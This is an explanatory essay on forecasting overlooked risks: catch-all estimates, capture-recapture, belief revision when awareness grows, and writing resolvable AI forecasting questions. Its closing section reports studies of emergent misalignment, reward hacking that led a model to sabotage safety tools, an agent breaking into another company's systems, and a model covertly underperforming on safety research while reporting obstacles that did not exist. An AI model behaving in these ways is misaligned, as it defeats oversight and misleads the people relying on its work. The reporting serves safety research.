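A forecaster can run the formula backwards. A 10 percent estimate for the catch-all is odds of 1 to 9. Dividing those odds by 0.45 and converting back to a probability gives about 20 percent, and dividing by 0.19 gives about 37 percent. This correction is rough, and it estimates what the forecaster would say if reminded of the missing items. It doesn't account for items the forecaster doesn't know about.

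The weight people give a catch-all also depends on the rest of the list. Brenner and Koehler report an earlier study in which people read about a murder with five suspects and judged how likely each was to be guilty. The probabilities added up to more than 100 percent, and the excess was larger when the story contained stronger evidence against all five. When a named possibility is convincing, people seem less inclined to consider the alternatives one by one. A catch-all is therefore probably most understated on a list with a vivid and well-argued danger at the top.

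Redelmeier and colleagues advise doctors to break up broad categories and compare similarly specific possibilities. A forecaster can do the same with the catch-all, using as prompts the oversights that Slovic and colleagues collected from real risk assessments. Experts had overlooked slow, cumulative effects, such as acid rain from coal-fired power stations. They had not expected levees to encourage so much building on flood plains that the average yearly loss would rise. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, one fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems because the designers had not kept the cables apart. Asking whether the new technology could go wrong in each of these ways turns part of "something else" into entries that people can judge. Forecasters can overdo this, since *Fault Trees* also reports that people thought a branch more important when they saw it as two separate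 pieces.

### Comparing two lists

A group can also estimate how many questions it missed by using capture–recapture, a method ecologists use to estimate fish populations. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back, and later catch a second batch. If 60 percent of the second batch have marks, then the ecologists probably marked about 60 percent of all the fish in the lake. The method works for questions if two teams make lists separately.

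Suppose that one team lists 30 questions about a technology and another lists 20, and that 12 questions are on both lists. The first team found 12 of the second team's 20, or 60 percent, so it probably found about 60 percent of all the questions. In general, if the lists have n₁ and n₂ entries and m in common, the estimated total is

N = n₁n₂ / m = 30 × 20 / 12 = 50.

Together the teams have found 30 + 20 − 12 = 38 different questions, which leaves about 12 that neither has found.

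The estimate is rough because the lists are short. An overlap of 10 would have given an estimate of 60 questions with 20 still missing, and an overlap of 14 would have given 43 with 7 missing. The overlap also depends on who decides whether two questions are the same. "Does each copy of an AI agent have a vote?" and "Who may vote once software can?" could count as one question or two. Someone outside both teams should decide this, preferably before anyone calculates the total.

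The larger problem is that the calculation assumes that a question on one team's list is no more likely than any other to be on the second team's list. That assumption fails when the teams think alike. Suppose there are really 100 questions, 40 of them obvious to people with the teams' training. One team finds 24 of the obvious questions and 6 of the others, and the second finds 20 of the obvious ones and none of the others. On average they will have 12 in common, because 24 × 20 / 40 = 12. The lists have 30 and 20 entries as before, so the estimate is again 50, but now 62 questions are missing from both lists instead of 12. In this example, the second team is twice as likely to find a question that the first team found as to find an average one, so the estimate is half the true total. More generally, if the second team is c times as likely, the estimate is about the true total divided by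 c.

Two panels of the practitioners who objected to home pregnancy tests might well have listed nearly the same worries and concluded that they had missed almost nothing. Two runs of the same language model are probably an even worse pair. The teams should differ in background and not talk to each other until both lists are finished. They should still cover the same subjects, because if one team looks only at law and the other only at medicine, their lists will barely overlap and the estimate of what both missed will be far too high.

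### The chance that the next finding is new

Some groups have a log of findings instead of two lists, and the same type of finding can appear in it many times, as in a log of AI incidents or a hospital's reports of side effects. Alan Turing devised an estimate for this kind of record while breaking German codes during the Second World War, and his assistant I. J. Good published it in 1953. If the log has n findings, and f₁ of them are of a type that appears only once, the chance that the next finding will be of a new type is about f₁ / n. With 100 findings and 15 types seen once, that chance is about 15 / 100 = 0.15.

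Of the 100 findings in the log, 15 are the only one of their type. Each of those 15 would look new to someone who had seen only the other 99. The next finding should be much like the ones in the log, so it has about a 15% chance of being of a new type.

A forecast of the next finding's type can use 0.15 as the probability of the catch-all category, instead of a guess.

The Good–Turing estimate does not show how many types are left to find, because a 15 percent chance could mean a few fairly common types or thousands of very rare ones. In 1984 the statistician Anne Chao showed how to get a lower limit using the number of types seen exactly twice, f₂. There are probably at least f₁² / (2f₂) unseen types, which is 225 / 10, or about 22, if 5 types in this log appear twice.

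Neither figure measures how serious the unseen types are. The first published report of a blood clot in a woman taking the pill would have been the only entry of its type, so a safety team should read such entries closely as well as count them. The estimates also depend on how finely the team sorts its findings, because narrow categories produce more types seen once. The estimates apply only while the findings keep coming from the same source. After the product or its users change, the old log is a poor guide to later findings, and the chance of something new is usually higher.

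### Questions with no chance of being found

Capture–recapture and Good–Turing both use how often people find the same thing twice to estimate how many things remain to be found. Neither estimate includes things that nobody could have found. No team in 1900 could have listed the question about leaded petrol and children's IQ. If several teams' lists had overlapped almost completely on dust, noise and frightened horses, the estimate of what was missing would still have been close to zero. The estimates therefore cover only questions that people could have asked but didn't, and a low estimate is no evidence that few questions were impossible to formulate at the time.

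Sinclair-Desgagné's *Mining for Unknown Unknowns* (2023) offers a way to search for items missing from the list, but not to estimate how many there are. He defines unknown unknowns as relevant future events that nobody can describe beforehand. His method is to make a table of known things and their known properties, then examine the blank cells. He proves that any discovery linking a known thing to a known property for the first time must fall in one of those cells. In 1923, a table of products containing lead could have had a tick for paint under "poisons children" and a blank for petrol, which would have been a good place to look. But a table has no cell for a property that nobody has thought of, and Sinclair-Desgagné accepts that nothing can be said about which new things or properties people will discover. He also leaves open whether the procedure is useful in practice.

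### Revising the probabilities when the list grows

When a group finds a possibility missing from its list, it has to give that possibility some probability and lower the probabilities of the others. Bayesian conditioning, the standard rule for learning from evidence, has no step for adding a possibility. It starts with a fixed set, and when evidence rules some possibilities out, it raises the probabilities of the rest in proportion until they add up to 1 again.

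The economists Eddie Dekel, Barton Lipman and Aldo Rustichini showed in 1998 that the standard models have no room for unawareness at all. Such a model contains a set of states, each a complete account of how things might be, and a person knows any statement that is true in every state. They placed three conditions on being unaware of something:

1. Someone who is unaware of a possibility does not know it, and does not know that he does not know it.
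2. Nobody can know that he is unaware of a particular possibility.
3. Someone who is unaware of a possibility is also unaware of being unaware of it.

Suppose Ann is unaware of fallout, and call this statement U. By the third condition she is unaware of U, so by the first she does not know that she does not know U. But by the second condition she cannot know U in any state, so "Ann does not know U" is true in every state. In a standard model, people know whatever is true in every state, so Ann does know that she does not know U. This contradicts the first result, so nobody in such a model can be unaware of anything.

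The conditions concern particular possibilities. Ann can still know that she has probably missed something, and a catch-all records exactly that.

*Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2013) proposes that when a new possibility appears, the probabilities of the old ones should shrink by the same proportion, so that the ratios between them stay the same. If two possibilities have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and a new one gets 0.2, the old ones fall to 0.48 and 0.32, which is still a ratio of 3 to 2. The name refers to running ordinary conditioning backwards, since ruling out the new possibility would return the other two to 0.6 and 0.4. The rule doesn't determine how much probability the new possibility should get, so the 0.2 has to be estimated some other way.

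Karni and Vierø build their possibilities from the actions a person can take and the consequences they can imagine. Each possibility states what every action would lead to, so two actions and two consequences give 2² = 4 possibilities. When Columbus sailed, he could imagine drowning, turning back or reaching India, but he could not imagine finding a new continent. Adding a third consequence to the first example gives 3² = 9 possibilities, and the four old ones share whatever probability the five new ones leave. Adding a third action instead gives 2³ = 8 possibilities, because each old one splits into two that together have the same probability as the original.

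A forecaster often doesn't need to shrink the old entries, because his list already has a catch-all. If the list reads 0.48, 0.32 and 0.20 for "something else", a newly discovered item can take, say, 0.12 out of the 0.20 and leave the other two entries unchanged. Many philosophers distrust this, partly because it is hard to say what evidence one should expect if "something else" is true. De Canson (2024), in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, argues that orthodox Bayesianism copes well with growing awareness, and that the supposed defects of catch-alls are no reason to amend it. Karni and Vierø (2016) later gave the person in their model a belief about how likely he is to discover consequences he cannot yet imagine. For practical forecasting, the catch-all seems the better method, provided that the forecaster replenishes it. A surprise is evidence that his list was worse than he thought, so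 the catch-all should not always shrink by the full probability given to the new item.

### Objections to reverse Bayesianism

*Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes* (Mahtani, 2020) gives two examples against reverse Bayesianism as a general rule. In one, you are staying at the flat that Bob, a tenant, shares with his landlord, and you hear singing in the shower. You give 0.5 to the landlord and 0.5 to Bob. Bob is the only tenant you know of, so you also give 0.5 to "the singer is a tenant". Then it occurs to you that there may be another tenant. Reverse Bayesianism requires all the old ratios to stay the same, so "Bob" and "a tenant" must remain equally likely, which leaves no probability for the other tenant. Intuitively, the landlord and Bob should both lose some probability, perhaps ending at a third each, and "a tenant" should rise to two-thirds.

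In Mahtani's other example, someone is about to toss a fair ten pence coin. You give heads and tails a probability of 0.5 each, and you think the tails side always shows a lion. Then you learn that some of these coins show Stonehenge instead. This case has the same structure as the flat, with Stonehenge in place of the other tenant, but heads must stay at 0.5 and only the lion should lose probability. If you treated the coin like the flat, you would give heads less than 0.5 just because the tails side might show a different picture. Mahtani concludes that no rule about ratios alone can give the right answer in both cases, and that the answer depends on the person's attitudes towards possibilities they have not yet thought of.

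Omissions affect a probability much less when it is based on a count of outcomes than when it is built up from a list of causes. About one new dam in 300 fails when its reservoir is first filled, according to Slovic and colleagues. An engineer who starts from that figure and then learns of a new way for dams to fail should keep the total and reduce the shares of the other causes, since the count already includes dams that failed in ways nobody had listed. An engineer who got the total by adding up known causes has to raise it.

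In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, Steele and Stefánsson accept that reverse Bayesianism is compelling under its original assumptions but deny that rationality requires it in general. In one of their examples, a cinema may be showing a French or a German film, either a thriller or a comedy. If you think German is twice as likely as French, it seems natural to keep that ratio when you realise the film could also be a drama. But if you also know that any drama there would be French, and you give dramas a probability of one quarter, German falls from two-thirds to one-half and French rises from one-third to one-half. The ratios between the detailed combinations, such as German thriller and French comedy, stay the same, but the ratio between the languages changes.

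Their deeper objection is that a new possibility can change what the old statements mean to a person and how they bear on one another. There is then no clear line between the beliefs the discovery affects and those it doesn't. A discovery can even eliminate an old possibility, and Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) later worked on a version of the rule that allows this.

Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, answers Mahtani by having a person first work out how the new possibility relates to the old ones and only then assign probabilities. The forecaster should ask whether the new item is an alternative to everything on the list or another way for an existing entry to come true, and what the old probabilities were based on. Reverse Bayesianism is a sensible default when the item is an alternative to everything and gives no evidence about which of the old entries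 is likelier.

The rules may be stricter for discoveries that people expect to make. In the summary of a talk based on further work with Steele, Stefánsson argues that rationality places surprisingly strict limits on how people can expect themselves to respond to such discoveries. If a forecaster is sure that the next few additions to his list will all lower his probability for its top entry, it would be odd for him to keep the higher probability until they arrive. If his log suggests that about one finding in seven will be of a new type, he should reserve some probability for new types now.

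## Turning a concern into a question that can be forecast

Most entries on a list of possible questions are worries, such as "AI may change who counts in society". A probability attached to a worry like this means little, because there is no date by which it can be judged right or wrong. The forecaster has to turn each worry into questions with definite answers, then choose the few that would be most informative.

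### Resolution criteria

Resolution criteria are the written rules for deciding a question's answer. They normally set a deadline, define the terms, name the source for the answer, and specify when to annul the question (cancel it without scoring anyone). Forecasters check them with the clairvoyance test, which a question passes if someone who could see the future perfectly could answer it without asking what it means.

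*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes how a team writing questions about AI risk for the Forecasting Research Institute turned one expert's concern into a question that could be forecast. The expert told them to watch for a "warning shot" in which AI locks many people out of control of their lives in some administrative matter, and the response is inadequate. The team listed several events, any of which would count if it happened in a single country by 2030. For example, AI systems might freeze the assets of at least 1 percent of the population for a year, or keep at least 5 percent of voting-age citizens from voting in a national election. To give forecasters a sense of scale, the team added that British banks froze nearly 800,000 accounts over suspected financial crime in 2019/2020.

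The writers considered several versions of a question for each worry. They asked how much of the worry each version captured, which events would wrongly count as a yes or a no, how easily someone could determine the answer, and how much a forecaster would have to keep in mind. They also changed thresholds that made one answer almost certain. The resulting question usually leaves out part of the worry. For example, their summary of the warning-shot question omits the expert's condition about an inadequate response.

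### Precision, relevance and question clusters

The psychologist Philip Tetlock led the Good Judgment Project, which won a forecasting tournament run by an American intelligence research agency. Tetlock (2015) says in *Edge Master Class 2015* that questions precise enough for a tournament tend to be about small things. Policymakers want to know whether the eurozone is stable, but a tournament question might be about Spanish bond yields, which reveal little about the eurozone's stability. He mentions critics who compare this to a drunkard looking for his keys under the lamp because the light is better there.

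His remedy is the question cluster, a set of small questions that each bear a little on the large one. To find out whether China is becoming more aggressive, a forecaster could ask about clashes with Japan around disputed islands, attempts to block American ships, fishing rights, drone sales and defence spending. Each answer should then shift the odds on the large question by a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the event would be if China were becoming more aggressive than if it were not:

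new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

Suppose a forecaster starts at 25 percent, or odds of 1 to 3, and three events each have a likelihood ratio of 1.5. One event raises the forecast to 33 percent, and all three raise it to 53 percent. But multiplying the odds by all three ratios is valid only if the events are separate pieces of evidence. If a single naval exercise caused all three, the forecast should stay near 33 percent.

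The political scientist Margaret Levi raised a similar doubt with Tetlock, saying that each event might be a response to its own circumstances and that together the events might not add up to anything. He agreed that they might not, and said only that they shift a debate toward one side or the other, which seems the right amount to claim. A cluster of questions helps most when people on both sides say beforehand which answers would change their minds, as Tetlock recommends.

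Scenarios can supply the large questions. *A Better Crystal Ball* (Scoblic and Tetlock, 2021) proposes combining scenarios with probability judgements about which of them will happen, and a cluster of questions provides a basis for those judgements.

Another way to keep the large question is to forecast what a panel of experts will say about it. Forecasters might predict whether specialists at the end of next year will judge Russia more aggressive than it was this year. Nobody has to define "aggressive" in advance, but the forecasters are predicting the specialists' opinions, and the specialists may share a mistake. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* recommends a related method, reciprocal scoring, in which top forecasters predict one another's judgements. Researchers can then score answers to questions that will not resolve for decades, though the method rewards agreement with good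 forecasters rather than accuracy.

### Conditional trees

A cluster can grow without limit, so the forecaster needs a way to rank its members. McCaslin and colleagues used conditional trees, diagrams in which each node is a possible event and each branch shows how that event would change the probability of a final outcome. Their final outcome was AI causing the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100.

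Between May 2022 and October 2023, the team interviewed 21 specialists, mostly in AI risk, and three superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. In about an hour, each person estimated the probability of the final outcome, then named events that were at least 10 percent likely and would greatly raise that probability, usually at three successive dates. The team wrote 75 questions from the answers. Eight superforecasters who doubted the danger spent about a minute rating each question. The team used those ratings, and others from colleagues who stood in for the worried specialists, to choose a shorter list. The superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each of the chosen questions.

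The ranking uses the value of information, or how much a forecaster expects the answer to reduce his uncertainty. Uncertainty about an event with probability p is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

which is 1 for an even chance and 0 for a certainty. If U is the final outcome and c is the event in the smaller question, the value of the question is

V = H(P(U)) − [P(c) × H(P(U given c)) + P(not c) × H(P(U given not c))].

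Dividing V by H(P(U)) gives the share of the uncertainty that the answer is expected to remove. A question about an event that would greatly change the forecast gets a low score if the event will almost certainly not happen.

For comparison, the team took ten of the most popular AI questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold Markets. The superforecasters rated 13 of the interview questions, and nine of these scored higher than all ten popular ones. Among questions resolving by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = .025). Among later questions they were eleven times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant. The most informative interview question, whether AI would kill more than a million people and no effective action would follow, would remove 6.3 percent of the uncertainty, compared with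 0.3 percent for the best popular question.

The comparison somewhat favors the method, because most of the 13 questions had passed a filter for informativeness, while the popular ones had only attracted many users. Some of the ninefold gap may therefore come from the filter rather than the interviews. One person can also dominate an average of eight people's answers. The warning-shot question scored 3.6 percent mainly because one superforecaster gave it a 0.5 percent chance but would have raised his estimate of extinction a hundredfold if it happened. Nobody knows yet whether people will change their minds as they say they will, because the first questions don't resolve until around 2030.

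The ranking of questions depends heavily on who does it. The superforecasters put the risk of extinction at 0.25 percent on average, and a separate group of 11 worried experts put it at 17 percent. The experts' most informative question was whether AI systems would still fail tests of both general ability and alignment (doing what their makers intend) in 2070. It removed 14.7 percent of the experts' uncertainty but 0.4 percent of the superforecasters'. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk (FRI)*, which covers a related project, reports that sceptics were rarely moved by theory but would respond to demonstrations of dangerous abilities. A set of questions chosen by one camp may therefore contain none that would persuade the other.

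Sometimes the camps think in different terms, which *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* calls thinking with different primitives. The paper suggests that forecasters borrow the structure of someone else's forecasting tree and fill in their own probabilities, which at least shows where they disagree.

*Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) describes a way to choose indicators without using probabilities. Experts name milestones on the way to a large change, then draw arrows showing which milestones make others possible. Those that lead to many others become the early warnings. The method suits new subjects where any number would be a guess, because it asks specialists only for what they know. Machine learning researchers, for instance, describe the limitations of the methods they use, and the organisers turn these into milestones. But a milestone can lead to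 many others and still be so certain to happen that watching for it provides no new information.

### A worked example: AI systems with interests of their own

Suppose the concern is whether society will treat AI systems as having interests of their own. "Society", "treat" and "interests" are all vague. Laws are a reasonable way to make them specific, because a law against cruelty applies to a whole country and its text is public. The question could then be whether, by 31 December 2040, at least three countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, will have a national law in force that forbids some treatment of AI systems for the systems' own sake.

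The law or its official explanatory notes must give the system's welfare or interests as a reason, so a law against damaging someone else's software does not count. A European Union regulation counts as one country, because otherwise a single regulation would settle the question.

Four smaller questions resolve much sooner:

1. By 31 December 2028, will at least three of the five companies whose AI assistants have the most monthly users forbid some treatment of their models, giving the models' own possible welfare as a reason? The latest user figures on the day the question opens fix the five companies, and their published terms of use decide the answer.
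2. By 31 December 2028, will a full chamber of a national parliament in an OECD country vote on a bill that would meet the standard in the large question? The official record decides. The bill need not pass, and votes in committee do not count.
3. In November 2028, will at least 30 percent of American adults agree that "it can be wrong to mistreat an AI system even if no person is harmed"? The forecaster pays a polling firm, named when the question opens, to put exactly these words to at least 1,000 people. If there is no poll by the end of the year, the question is void.
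4. By 31 December 2028, will the American or the European patent office grant a patent that names an AI system as the only inventor? A grant counts even if a court later cancels it.

Suppose the forecaster gives the large question a 10 percent chance of a yes (this and the other numbers in the table are invented for illustration). For each smaller question, he needs to estimate only the chance of a yes and his forecast for the large question after a yes. His forecast after a no can be calculated from these and the 10 percent. For the poll, it is (10 − 0.4 × 16) / 0.6 = 6 percent. People who guess all the numbers separately often contradict themselves, and McCaslin and colleagues had to prompt their forecasters to revise inconsistent answers.

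| Question | Chance of yes | Forecast after yes | Forecast after no | Average change, in points | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company rules | 50% | 13% | 7% | 3.0 | 1.6% |
| Parliamentary vote | 4% | 35% | 9% | 2.0 | 3.0% |
| Poll | 40% | 16% | 6% | 4.8 | 4.0% |
| Patent | 5% | 12% | 9.9% | 0.2 | 0.03% |

For the poll, the calculation is

V = 0.4690 − (0.4 × 0.6343 + 0.6 × 0.3274) = 0.0188,

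and 0.0188 / 0.4690 is 4.0 percent.

A parliamentary vote would change the forecast most if it happened, raising it from 10 to 35 percent. But it probably will not happen by 2028, and a forecaster who already expects no vote learns little when none takes place. The poll changes the forecast most on average, because either answer would be informative. This ranking depends on the guesses. If the forecaster gave the vote a 10 percent chance instead of 4, the vote would remove about 8 percent of the uncertainty and come first.

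The patent question has the clearest resolution criteria but is almost worthless. Patent law concerns who made an invention, so an office could name a machine as inventor without believing that it has any interests. South Africa's patent office granted a patent naming a machine as inventor in 2021.

The four scores cannot be added together, because a change in public feeling could produce both the company rules and the poll result. McCaslin and colleagues dealt with this by asking superforecasters about all 16 combinations of yes and no answers to four leading questions. On average, four yeses would multiply their estimate of extinction risk by 10.7, and four noes would multiply it by 0.3.

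The scores also don't account for when a question resolves. In the same study, the worried experts found questions resolving between 2040 and 2070 about nine times as informative as those resolving by 2030. This is expected because later events lie closer to the outcome, but the answers may come too late to inform decisions. If a parliament is likely to take up the treatment of AI systems in 2030, a fairly informative question that resolves in 2028 is more useful than a highly informative one that resolves in 2035.

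### Questions written by machines

All this takes a lot of work, so researchers have tried to automate it. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* describes a system that produced 1,499 questions from 2,500 texts, mostly news articles. Some agents drafted questions from each text, and others added resolution criteria. The system used web searches; in earlier trials without them, models had written questions about events that had already been postponed. Other agents then checked each question for quality, ambiguity and whether an agent could resolve it. Only questions with top marks on all three were kept, and after duplicates were removed, about one in nine of the 14,073 drafts remained.

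Expert forecasters rated 149 of the surviving questions. They accepted about 75 percent, called 17 percent trivial or uninteresting, and rejected 8 percent as ambiguous or otherwise flawed. In a separate check, an expert forecaster settled 100 of the questions by hand, taking 13 minutes each on average, and had to annul three. A US government shutdown had stopped the data collection for one, and the sources named in the criteria for the other two did not publish the figure.

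From this the researchers estimate that about 4 percent of the questions need annulling, compared with about 8 percent on Metaculus. With a sample of 100, the true rate could be from 1 to 8 percent, so the system may be no better than the human writers. Its questions also ran for three months at most, while some on Metaculus stay open for years, which leaves more time for something to invalidate them.

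The agents that resolved the questions also made mistakes, in about 5 percent of cases. They had the most trouble confirming that something obscure had not happened, such as a minor addition to a sanctions list, because finding no news of it proves little. Some questions were sound but too easy. When a large institution announced a plan, the system often asked whether the plan would be carried out within three months, and the answer was almost always no.

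The bigger limitation for anyone preparing for a new technology is the subject matter. Questions drawn from the news covered regulation, markets, wars, court cases, sport and hurricanes, and the researchers acknowledge that this favours current affairs over science and technology. *Paper-to-Forecast* (Hillebrandt, 2026) starts from research papers instead. Its pipeline has 13 stages, including filters for importance and neglect, a hostile review of each question, and a step that breaks questions into parts. Research papers are a better source of early questions than newspapers, but somebody still has to decide which large question the small ones serve. It is sensible for people to choose the concern and decide how the questions relate to it, and for machines to draft versions of the questions and look for loopholes.

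### Expert panels on AI

The largest continuing attempt to ask such questions about AI is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a monthly survey of experts, superforecasters and the general public (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). Some rounds ask a cluster of related questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers a round on AI speeding up its own development, with questions on research, hiring, company valuations and the construction of large data centres.

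The round of May and June 2026 used conditional questions. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 2 percent chance that AI would cause the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within some five-year period by 2100 if AI progress up to 2030 was slow, and 10 percent if it was rapid. Knowing the speed of progress would thus be informative, at least to these experts.

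A precise question can still produce a confusing answer, as happened with an early question in the series. The organisers described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and asked what percentage of the panel would eventually choose each one as the best match. The average expert's answer for "rapid" was 23 percent. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* first presented this as a 23 percent chance of rapid progress, and the institute corrected the wording after readers objected. The share of the panel choosing "rapid" differs from the probability of rapid progress because a forecaster who is certain that 23 percent will choose it believes there is no chance that a majority will.

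### How the questions go wrong

The most common mistake is to report the number and forget the worry behind the question, so that a forecast about patents is treated as a forecast about interests. Each question should come with a sentence stating the worry behind it and the main way the answer could mislead. In the worked example, the question on company rules needs this most, because a company might adopt such a rule for publicity and drop it a year later.

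The wording may also depend on present categories lasting. In the June 2026 survey, experts forecast when the American, British or European authorities would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds, and the median expert gave a 50% chance of this by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the American government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two of its models. The order did not count, because the models were already public. The question was written on the assumption that governments would act at release, as they do with a new drug. A question about whether a government would cut off access to a model would have covered the order.

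Definitions can also change. A question written in 1960 about whether a particular patient would be dead by a certain date might have had two answers by 1970, because doctors had begun to use a new definition of death. The criteria should therefore state what happens if a key term changes its meaning. One solution is to keep the definition in force when the question opened and ask a panel, named in advance, to report separately whether the worry came true in a form the wording didn't cover. Forecasters would still be scored on the original wording, but people using the forecasts would also see the panel's report.

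Finally, forecasting questions are fixed before new issues emerge. The interviews behind the conditional trees asked only for events that seemed at least 10 percent likely, so they left out less likely events as well as any that nobody had thought of. Answer options are also fixed in advance. When the panel's three progress scenarios came out in late 2025, critics complained that there was no "none of these" option and that even the slow scenario assumed a lot of progress. In that scenario, AI in 2030 could do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours. AI agents now often finish programming tasks of that length, so the slow scenario already seems to describe programming today.

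The simplest remedy is to set a date for reviewing the questions. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the panel answered one of its first questions again after about a year, which shows how opinion has moved. At the review, the group should also check whether each question still bears on the concern behind it. If one does not, the group should add a new version and keep the old one open, because rewriting an open question makes past forecasts impossible to score.

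Each round should also reserve a place for a question that nobody had proposed before the previous round. People outside the group should be able to fill it, since the existing questions already reflect what the original members notice. The group can also forecast its own omissions by asking, "At the next review, will an outside panel judge that something missing from this set matters more than at least one question in it?" The review sets a date for the answer, and the panel decides it. If the answer is repeatedly yes, the group should spend less time refining its existing questions and more time looking for others.

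## Finding AI behaviour that nobody thought to test for

Once a technology exists, people can watch it work to look for questions they missed. AI researchers can do this more easily than doctors could with the ventilator, because they can run a model thousands of times and read everything it writes. They still often don't know what to look for. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley et al., February 2025) reported that language models trained to write insecure code also began to praise the Nazis and to say that AI should enslave humanity.

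### Emergent misalignment

A model is misaligned if it acts against what its makers and users want. Emergent misalignment occurs when training on one narrow task makes a model misaligned in general.

Betley, a researcher at the nonprofit Truthful AI, and his colleagues fine-tuned large models such as OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished models a little further on a small, specialised dataset. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), the dataset had 6,000 examples, each a request for code followed by an answer with a security flaw. No label marked the code as unsafe. The fine-tuned models gave clearly misaligned answers 20 percent of the time on a selection of questions and 5.9 percent of the time on a larger set, while the original GPT-4o almost never did.

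The researchers found this by accident while studying whether models can describe their own behaviour. They asked the model to rate the security of its code, and it gave a fairly accurate 15 out of 100. They then asked it to rate its alignment, and it answered 40. Betley mentioned this to his wife, the computer scientist Anna Sztyber-Betley, who suggested asking the model for a napalm recipe. It refused. The alarming answers came only when the researchers asked harmless questions, such as what to do when bored.

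Refusing dangerous requests was a standard safety test, and the model passed it on this request. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) recounts earlier findings that fine-tuning can make a model refuse less, sometimes even when the new training data is harmless. So people had asked whether fine-tuning makes a model more useful to a malicious user, but not whether it makes a model give malicious advice to an ordinary user. They could have asked the second question, since it needed no new concept. The committee that studied the dust from a nuclear war but not the smoke had come about as close to the question it missed.

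Before publishing, Betley and colleagues gave AI safety researchers a long list of possible experimental results, including the real ones, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers found the real results highly surprising, especially the references to Hitler and the hostility to humans. They were probably even further from predicting the effect than the survey suggests, because they only had to judge results someone else had written down, and people find a possibility more believable once it has been named.

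### Replications and explanations

Other groups soon produced the same effect with different data. Quanta Magazine reports that researchers at Imperial College London trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports, and that these models gave malicious answers up to 40 percent of the time. When Betley's team tried smaller models, GPT-3.5 Turbo misbehaved less often than GPT-4o. GPT-4o mini misbehaved only when the question asked for code, so a team that could afford only the smallest model might have missed the effect.

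A model can learn bad behaviour even when nobody deliberately plants bad examples in its training. IBTimes UK's *Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward* describes a study that Anthropic published in November 2025. The study looked at a model trained in real coding environments used to develop Claude, Anthropic's family of models. The model learned reward hacking, which means getting high marks by exploiting flaws in the grading. It then cooperated with malicious users and sabotaged safety tools, though nobody had trained it to do either.

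OpenAI researchers proposed in June 2025 that models learn many personas from their original training text, and that fine-tuning on bad examples strengthens a toxic one. They also found that further fine-tuning could reverse the effect. In a control experiment that fits this account, the original team presented the same insecure code as material for a security course, and the broad misalignment largely disappeared. The apparent intention behind the examples therefore seems to matter more than the code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies a pattern of internal activity that is common to four unrelated kinds of bad data and exists before any fine-tuning. Blocking the pattern during fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7 percent to zero, and adding it to an untouched model raised them to as much as 45.4 percent. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*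 (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues used a model's activity before fine-tuning to predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards.

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) is more sceptical. Its experiments also induced misalignment, but the results varied greatly with minor features of the data. A few good examples seemed to cure the model almost at once, but the researchers traced most of this to differences in answer length. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* adds that the measured rate shifts substantially when a different judge scores the same answers, and it treats the cause as unsettled. The effect itself is well established, since even the sceptics reproduced it. But the rates are weak evidence about models in general, and a forecaster whose question depends on one of them should name the data and the judge.

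### A warning that came early

Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, raised a related concern 65 years earlier in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He disputed the common view that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it. Draughts programs of the time could beat their own programmers after 10 to 20 hours of practice, using tactics the programmers had not foreseen. Machines also act faster than people can follow, so people may understand what a machine is doing only after it has finished. Wiener concluded that people who cannot step in must be sure from the start that the machine's purpose is "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

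In one of his examples, a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity makes so many unsaleable bottles that its owner goes bankrupt before he learns he should have stopped it six months earlier. In another, a machine learns from war games how to fight a nuclear war. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points and destroy the country.

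Wiener's warning describes some recent incidents well. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Scientific American that an instruction meant as "just solve this task" had turned into something clearly unintended. But the warning would not have helped anyone find emergent misalignment. Betley's team trained a model to write insecure code, and it did so as intended. The trouble appeared in conversations about boredom and marriage, which had nothing to do with code.

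The reward hacking study connects the two. A flawed grading scheme is an imitation of the real purpose, as Wiener feared, but he did not suggest that a machine that learned to cheat on one task would then misbehave on others. He asked the right question early, but it was too general to help a tester decide what to try. The question about motor fumes was roughly similar in relation to the later one about lead and children's intelligence.

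### Open-ended testing by people

The simplest way to find the specific questions is for people to use a model without a script and notice anything odd. Someone who knows what is normal can spot strange behaviour this way even if no test covers it. In 2026, OpenAI researchers noticed that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on safety research than they expected. It added unnecessary steps, abandoned solutions that worked, and reported obstacles that did not exist. Their automated monitors had not flagged this as misalignment, according to the OpenAI report quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. The researchers then gave the model matched coding tasks, some described as safety research and some as work on capabilities. It met about 10 percent of the grading criteria on the safety tasks and 16 percent on the capabilities tasks.

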